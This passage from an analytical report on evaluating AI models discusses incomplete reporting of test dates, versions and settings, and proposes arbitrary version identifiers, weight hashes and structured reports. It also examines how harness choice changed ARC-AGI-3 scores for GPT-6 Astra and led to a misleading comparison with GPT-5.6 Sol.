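Journal quality and field explain part of the gap in dates. In *Frontier Lag*, 28 per cent of medical papers gave a date, against 5 per cent of programming papers. Medicine supplies half of the readable full texts but only a third of the whole collection. If papers without readable text give dates as often as others in their field, the rate for the whole collection would be nearer 15 per cent than 18.4. The audit also counts a missing date against every paper, although a date adds little when a team ran weights it had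 downloaded and kept. The odds of giving a date were three to five times as high for papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are mostly closed, as for papers on smaller model families, so researchers seem to have some sense of when the date matters.

Missing dates limited the audit's own findings. Gringras and Salahshoor needed each paper's test date to measure how far its model lagged behind the best one available. Where a paper gave no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, which produced the median lag of 10.45 points. The median would have been 14.84 if they had assumed testing on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they had assumed a full year's delay. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so each month of uncertainty about a date adds about a point of uncertainty about the lag. Among the 746 papers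 with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52. Either teams that state their dates also use newer models, or the 180-day assumption exaggerates the lag for the other papers, and the published papers don't contain the information needed to tell which.

Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2 per cent) disclosed every setting that applied to their main model, and none of the 705 papers on education did. The overall share rose from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 3.0 per cent in 2026. This is a strict test, because a paper fails if it omits even one setting. Omitting the reasoning mode does more harm than omitting some of the others, because a reader who doesn't know whether reasoning was on can't tell which of two very different products was tested.

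### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An abstract can also omit a system's identity even when the methods section reports it in full. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with reasoning off, no tools and no web search. Its abstract states that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then runs a headline about AI, and a doctor who reads it reasonably concludes that no current system can diagnose patients.

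They estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class. They corrected DeepSeek's raw figure of about 42 per cent by comparing its judgements with a few hundred abstracts that the two of them had labelled by hand. DeepSeek recognised about 75 per cent of the abstracts that made general claims and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the others. If the true share were 53 per cent, it would therefore flag 0.75 × 53 + 0.05 × 47, or about 42 per cent.

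The estimate would be 50.2 per cent with one author's labels as the reference and 58.6 per cent with the other's. The two had planned for an independent third reviewer to settle their disagreements, but instead a language model applied the rules under the direction of one of them. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "about half".

Not all of these abstracts are at fault. A conclusion about language models in general may be reasonable if the study tested a dozen leading models, but the audit counts it the same as one based on a single cheap model. The audit also can't show that any conclusion is wrong, since nobody reran the studies with better models or settings. It does establish that readers often can't trace a claim back to a particular system. The search probably found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in the two topic areas that Gringras and Salahshoor checked,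 but the papers it missed tested slightly older models on average, so a complete search probably wouldn't give a better picture.

### Complete reports that are wrong

A researcher can fill in every item on these lists and still describe the wrong system. The serving software may ignore a setting, as it did in Liu and Han's tests, or the provider may submit a special version, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. An audit of published papers can't detect such errors because it compares the papers with a checklist, not with the systems themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is similarly limited by design to assessing how well developers report their tests, so a developer could comply with it fully and still publish a poor evaluation.

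Detailed reporting is useful even for closed models, where most of the entries repeat what the provider has said. If a Claude Code score for Opus 4.6 is dated 1 April 2026, readers can see from Anthropic's published dates that two of the changes behind users' complaints were in force that day. Without the date, they couldn't tell whether those changes applied. Reporting an attribute also lets others show that the entry is false if it is.

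Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as how a developer got a model to give its best answers about pathogens. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers leave such details out of the public report without losing credit if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in a statement. The same arrangement could cover a model's version. If the body only received a document, it could confirm that the developer had made a claim about the version, but not that the claim was plausible. To check that, it could run its own questions on the tested and released versions.

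### Version identifiers that reveal nothing else

Developers have commercial reasons to be vague about versions, but evaluators need to know whether two tests used the same version. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes a privacy problem as an overlap between the information the owner wants to keep private and the information the evaluator needs. Details of the model's version fall into both categories.

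*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* proposes giving each version a unique but arbitrary identifier. Suppose a developer labels the checkpoint that an institute tested in March "7f3a" and the product it sells in June "c09e". The institute learns only that the two versions differ. If the product also carried the label "7f3a", the March results would apply to it. The labels must be arbitrary because consecutive numbers would reveal how many versions the developer had made in between. The paper also raises the possibility of publishing the identifiers so that customers could compare them too.

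Secrecy is a strong objection to publishing a model's architecture but a weak one to this scheme. Public identifiers would still show how often a developer changes its product, which some developers would prefer to keep private. But customers who have built software on a model need to know when it changes, and their interest seems stronger.

Deciding when a version is new is harder. An identifier that covered only the weights would have stayed the same when Anthropic's faulty servers put Thai words into English answers, while one that covered everything would change with every software update, and customers would soon ignore it. Developers could solve this with separate identifiers for the weights, the system prompt, the safeguards and the serving software. If only the safeguards identifier changed, an evaluator would know to repeat the tests on sensitive topics and could probably keep the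 mathematics scores.

An arbitrary identifier also relies on the honesty of the developer, who could give two versions the same label. A hash of the weights would be harder to abuse, because the developer can't choose it, and nobody can recover the weights from it. An auditor who later inspected the stored file could use the hash to check whether it was the file the developer had reported. A published hash would also expose a vendor that sold an unaltered open-weights model as its own, though the vendor could avoid detection by changing one weight slightly. A hash can't show that the reported file produced the answers customers received, which would require attestation from the hardware.

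### Reports that software can read

Most papers describe their tests in ordinary prose, and extracting the details is error-prone. Gringras and Salahshoor had three language models from different companies read the titles and abstracts of 150 papers and identify the main model tested. All three gave the same answer for only 79 per cent of the papers. The main model is one of the simplest facts about a study, so details such as the harness or the number of runs are likely to be harder to extract.

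A shared format with one field for each attribute would remove most of this guesswork. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides a three-page template, which at least puts the answers in a predictable order. It also requires everything to appear in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a web tool that takes a paper's identifier and returns its distance from the best model of the time and a list of undisclosed settings. With structured reports, such a tool could read the settings directly.

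Structured reports would also make contradictions easier to find. If two teams reported the same identifier, settings and questions but scores 15 points apart, a program could flag the pair for investigation. However, entries in a shared format can still be false or uninformative. If an author types "version not specified", a program that only counts empty fields would mark the report as complete.

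### A minimal report, filled in

The table shows a short report on an invented test of an invented commercial model, Larkspur 3 Pro. A hospital's research team asked the model the same 400 multiple-choice questions about drug interactions once a day for three days. The last column shows who can confirm each entry.

| Item | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Larkspur 3 Pro, identifier larkspur-3-pro-2026-08-14, returned with every answer | Provider |
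| Weights | Closed, no hash available | Provider |
| Tuning | Product as sold, with no further training by the team | Team and provider |
| Access | Provider's own programming interface, not the chat app | Team, from its logs |
| Dates | 2026-09-14, 2026-09-15 and 2026-09-16, one run a day | Team, from its logs |
| Reasoning | On, with "high" effort requested | Team for the request, provider for what ran |
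| Tools and harness | No tools, one question per conversation, script published | Anyone who reads the script |
| Prompt and temperature | Full prompt published, provider's default temperature | Anyone for the prompt, provider for the temperature |
| Safeguards | Provider's standard filters; 12 answers refused and marked wrong | Team, from its logs |
| Result | 972 of 1,200 answers correct (81.0%), 95% interval 77 to 85 | Anyone, from the published answers |
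| Conclusion | Applies to this version with these settings | Any reader |

The interval treats the three answers to each question as one, because repeating a question gives little new information about how the model would do on other questions. This treatment is slightly cautious. With the entry on safeguards, a reader can recalculate the score without the refusals, which gives 972 out of 1,188, or 81.8 per cent. If the weights were open and the team had run the model itself, the first two entries would contain a download address and a hash, and anyone could confirm them.

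The last entry should also apply to the abstract. "Larkspur 3 Pro, with reasoning on and no tools, answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly" is only nine words longer than "AI answers most questions about drug interactions correctly", and a doctor who reads it a year later can see that it concerns an old model.

Suppose the provider announces in October that a fault affected some of its servers from 15 to 20 September. Because the team recorded the dates and kept the answers from each day, it can set aside the second and third runs and publish a corrected score from the first. If the report had given only the model's name and the score, readers would not know that the fault might have affected the score.

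## Same conditions for every system, or each system at its best?

Suppose the hospital team wants to know whether a rival model is better than Larkspur 3 Pro. It could give the rival the same 400 questions with the same prompt. But if the rival's developer trained it on questions laid out differently, the rival may score below its ability with that prompt. The team could instead look for the best prompt and settings for each model, but then the two models would not have taken quite the same test. Evaluators disagree about which of these procedures gives a fair, or "apples to apples", comparison.

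### Matching the conditions or tuning them

The argument for matching conditions is that when only the model differs, only the model or chance can explain a gap in scores. HELM, a 2022 evaluation framework that Harding and Sharadin discuss, gives every model the same prompts, although it varies some other conditions. Its designers accept that other prompts would raise some scores and might change the ranking. They argue that prompts are part of how users behave, and they hope that future models will all respond equally well to the same prompts.

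Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is distinct from what its users can do with it. The same conditions can hold back one model more than another, a point they borrow from research that compares species. Testing a pigeon and a rat in the same bright light, for example, handicaps the rat, which is active at night. Models differ in architecture, training data and tuning, so one prompt is unlikely to suit them all equally.

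Their procedure for a fair comparison follows from their account of ability, which counts only a model's attempts at the task. The evaluator tries each model under several sets of background conditions that could occur in the intended use, then compares the models' success rates, each measured under that model's best conditions.

Suppose model A scores 70 per cent with a plain prompt and 71 when told to work step by step, while model B scores 62 and 78. A wins with the plain prompt, but the procedure compares each model's best score, so B wins by 78 to 71. A third prompt containing the answers might take B to 100 per cent, but that score wouldn't count, because repeating a supplied answer is not an attempt at the task. Without this rule, an evaluator could give a favoured model any score they liked.

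Harding and Sharadin call this a partial answer, and it has several gaps. Nobody can try every prompt, so the comparison uses only the best conditions someone found, and a model whose developer searched harder has an advantage. If an evaluator picks the best of many prompts using the same questions that produce the final score, luck can raise that score, so the evaluator should tune on one set of questions and test on another. Counting only the questions a model attempts is a reasonable way to judge ability, but it can favour a model that few customers would choose. The model that refused 60 of 100 sums and got 38 of the other 40 right would beat one that got 90 of the 100 right.

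### Three designs

An evaluator can use one fixed harness for all models, run every model in every harness, or let each developer use its own best setup under an equal budget, and each design supports a different claim.

| Design | What the evaluator holds equal | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Locked harness | Harness, tools, tasks and scoring | Model A beats model B in this harness |
| Grid | Tasks and scoring, with every model in every harness | A beats B in all these harnesses, or their order depends on the harness |
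| Own best setup | Tasks, scoring and budget | A's developer offers a better system than B's for the same money |

Zhang and colleagues, who want every agent score published with its harness, accept both the locked harness and the grid as valid ways to compare models. A locked harness gives a clean ranking with the fewest runs, since ten models need only ten sets. But the ranking holds only for that harness, whose design may suit some models better than others. They think averaging over many benchmarks does not remove this problem, because each benchmark has its own harness and there is no reason for the effects to cancel.

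A grid of ten models and five harnesses needs 50 sets of runs, but it is the only one of these designs that can show whether a model still leads when the harness changes. Its results can also be split into the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction, as in the earlier comparisons of harnesses.

Letting each developer use its own setup gives buyers a useful comparison, provided that the budget is equal. Otherwise a developer can raise its score by spending more, as OpenAI did with o3 preview, which generated 1,024 samples for each task. ARC Prize, which ran that test, now limits what outside entrants can spend. Its testing policy allows a submitted system at most $10,000 in running costs and 12 hours to finish, and ARC Prize checks selected entries on tasks that are not public.

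Money is an imperfect measure of the budget. ARC Prize counts cost at retail prices, so a developer can make its model look more efficient by cutting the price. Engineering time is even harder to equalise, because developers know their own models best and have more reason to tune them. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, it gave Astra an extra instruction similar to one the model receives in Codex. It says it did not optimise the instruction for the test, and Astra still scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5 (64.5 against 64.9 per cent on the extended version). But equal spending per run would not have revealed that Astra had received this help.

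### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Humans can solve all of the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs. As a baseline for each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from tests on about 500 members of the public.

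In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, both from the same hidden games, the Semi-Private set. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for every provider, in which the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a provider built to manage its own model's memory. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

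ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six of Astra's effort settings. The costs in the table are to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
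| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max and high. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at max effort. Within the Standard harness, it scored nearly 18 points higher with no reasoning than at low effort. Perhaps a model that does little private reasoning loses less when the harness discards it, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed.

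ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every provider's model uses the same interface. The harness supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The concern behind this policy predates Astra. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers who build a system around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

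OpenAI had made the opposite case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the benchmark. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with this harness. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, it scored 38.3 per cent and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

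OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them measures a setup that few customers use. It recommends comparing models with both turned on. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra confirm that these features can make a very large difference. Those runs do not show how much each feature contributes, because the Provider Adapter uses both.

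OpenAI sometimes prefers a common setup to each developer's own. On the page that launched Astra, it used one generic harness "for a fair comparison" of how often different companies' models cause harm while operating a computer, and left out the extra protections in its own products. This is consistent if the claim is about the models. But the ARC-AGI-3 row on the same page lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, Sol at 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. OpenAI states in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from the Standard harness.

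### Whether any harness is neutral

The same harness can affect models differently. The Standard harness tests both whether a model can learn a game and whether it can write down its findings before its private reasoning disappears. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning is therefore at a disadvantage, however well it understands the game. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older style of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, conditions differed between providers even in the harness meant to equalise them.

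ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give humans and AI systems the same procedure. The human players had no notepad, but they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, a model has notes but loses its thoughts, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize used a Provider Adapter run when it reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

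Giving models more help can also bias a comparison. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark has an agent collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records as many marks as correct ones. When the researchers left the harness's tasks to the model and checked the records against the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.974. Neither change alone separated the models properly. The stripped-down harness had its own bias, though, because a weak model could fail merely by miscopying a long list of records.

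Their test for a valid claim is whether the model, not the harness, makes the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure. If the harness makes them, the evaluator can hand them back to the model or report the score as the whole system's. Under this test, the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about memory. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. If deciding what to remember is part of that, the Standard harness rightly leaves that decision to the model. If not, the harness adds a difficulty the benchmark doesn't claim to measure.

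The Provider Adapter preserves and condenses what has already happened, so it at least does not play the games for the model. According to the website Noqta, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, makes a similar distinction, objecting to harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost. The Duke result shows how to check for the first kind, since a harness that contains the solution should fail when the game changes.

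ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It can see the notes, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The Provider Adapter also differs for each provider, so its scores compare models together with their providers' memory features. Those scores can no longer separate the strongest models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter, a tenth of a point above its predecessor. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, which is the right solution as long as people who quote the scores keep the labels.

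### Astra and Sol compared step by step

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 per cent spread widely, and acknowledges that TNW itself had published it without mentioning the harnesses. To judge whether the two scores support the claim that Astra is a better model than Sol, one can list the attributes that differ and decide how each affects that claim.

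| Attribute | Astra's 99.9% | Sol's 7.8% | Role in a claim about the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What the claim is about |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | Standard | Must match |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max | Must match, or both must be at their best |
| Date | September 2026 | By 24 July 2026 | Matters if the games or the harness changed |
| Cost of the run | $18,817 | Not in OpenAI's table | Matters for claims about value |

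The task set and scoring were the same, since ARC Prize uses the Semi-Private games for all its verified scores. Sol's effort setting comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize has a matching score for Astra, 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at max effort. The test date leaves a small uncertainty, but ARC Prize publishes the harness code, so anyone can check whether it changed between the two tests.

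On the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3, with one run each in the Standard harness at max effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Astra's lead of about 55 points is still very large, but the original comparison badly overstated it at 92 points.

A customer might care about a different claim, that OpenAI's new model is better than its old one when both use the company's own memory features. The harness is then part of the claim, and Sol's score is the one that needs replacing. OpenAI published Sol's result with these features only for the public games. If the features multiplied Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor as on the public ones, it would rise from 7.8 per cent to about 22. If they added the same 25 points, it would rise to about 33. Sol would still be far behind in either case, but these are guesses, so the customer should ask for Sol to be run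 on the hidden games with the features on.

The comparison with Opus 5 is harder to correct. OpenAI's table puts Astra almost 70 points ahead. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 in July, so it ran the model only at high effort, where it scored 30.2 per cent. Astra scored 54.8 per cent at high effort in the Standard harness, which reduces the lead to about 25 points. But each company defines "high" for itself, so the two settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning. ARC Prize also tested Astra at six effort settings and Opus 5 at only one, which gave it more chances to find Astra's best setting. Astra did beat the only July score for Opus 5 at five of its six settings in the Standard harness. These results don't show how Opus 5 would do with memory features designed by Anthropic.

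The benchmark's own version has to match too. OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Opus 5 scored 63.1 on the same version, about two points higher. But it scored 51 on version 4.3.2, and comparing that score with Astra's 61.2 would wrongly put Astra ten points ahead. Smaller changes can also matter. OpenAI notes that the Claude scores it lists for BenchCAD, a design benchmark, reflect three modifications to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it used Claude scores from the official settings rather than those Anthropic obtained with modified tasks and grading.

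Similarly, scores on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are not comparable with scores on the hidden games. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects lower scores on them, but Sol scored higher on them in the official harness (13.3 against 7.8 per cent). A reader therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that one set is always easier. Sol's 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent from the hidden games, so these scores don't show that Sol beats Opus 5.

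### Comparison classes

Software can do much of this checking. It can put every score into a comparison class, a group of results obtained under conditions similar enough to compare, and warn anyone who tries to rank scores from different classes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed for choosing models for business software. The testbed blocks such comparisons instead of just warning about them. It stores each measurement with its context and the identity of the test plan, which it freezes and hashes before the test.

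In a simple version, each score could carry fields for the benchmark, its version, the task set, the harness and the effort setting, and the program would compare these fields before ranking two scores. For Astra's 99.9 and Sol's 7.8, it would report that the harness and effort differ, and it could offer 62.7 as the Astra score with matching fields. Scores belong to the same class only if their fields match exactly, so the classes cannot overlap or form chains, as groups of systems that merely behave alike can.

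Deciding which fields should define a class is difficult. If the class includes every detail, such as the harness release and the day of the test, almost every score will be in a class of its own and the tool will almost never allow a comparison. If it includes only the benchmark's name, the tool will allow the Astra and Sol error. The best solution is to store all the fields and choose which ones must match based on the claim being made. Someone ranking models would require the same harness, while someone choosing a product would let the harness vary and require the same budget. The tool should then display the chosen fields next to the ranking.

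Grynets and colleagues also show how a comparison class can allow for tuning. They look for a prompt that suits each model and record how much it gains over a baseline prompt, so readers can see both the matched score and the tuned one. They also treat the deployment they tuned the prompt for as part of the result's identity, because the same configuration change raised a classifier's accuracy by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and made no difference in a third.

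### Evidence that the design changes the ranking

The choice of design matters most if it changes how the models rank. Some published cases suggest that it does, although not all are strong. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, in its four included harnesses. One model's average reward moved by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models changed. Two evaluators who each chose a different harness and used it for all the models could therefore have published different winners.

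Zhang and colleagues take a much weaker case from a public leaderboard. Adding a search tool to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The tool raised the models' scores by between 2.1 and 2.2 points. If both models received it, their order could change only if their scores had been within about a tenth of a point of each other, which is one task in a thousand. If only one received it, the reversal is the effect of giving that model an extra tool.

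Better evidence would come from running the same models on the same tasks under a locked harness and under each developer's own setup, several times each. Each developer would tune on tasks separate from the test tasks, with the same limits on money and engineering time. The result to look for is a reversal in ranking larger than the variation between reruns. Suppose model A leads by four points in the locked harness and model B leads by four when each uses its own setup, and each lead has a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap between them has then shifted by eight points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If most close pairs kept their order, evaluators could go on using the cheaper locked harness.

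The models to compare on ARC-AGI-3 are Sol and Opus 5. Opus 5 leads by more than 20 points in the Standard harness, while OpenAI claims that Sol wins with its own settings. Settling this would require scoring both models on the hidden games, each with its own provider's memory features. Repeating the runs would be expensive. At the prices ARC Prize paid for Astra's best settings, three runs in each harness would cost about $135,000 for that model alone. ARC Prize's policy is to make a single run and spend no more than $10,000 on it, but all twelve of Astra's published runs exceeded that limit.
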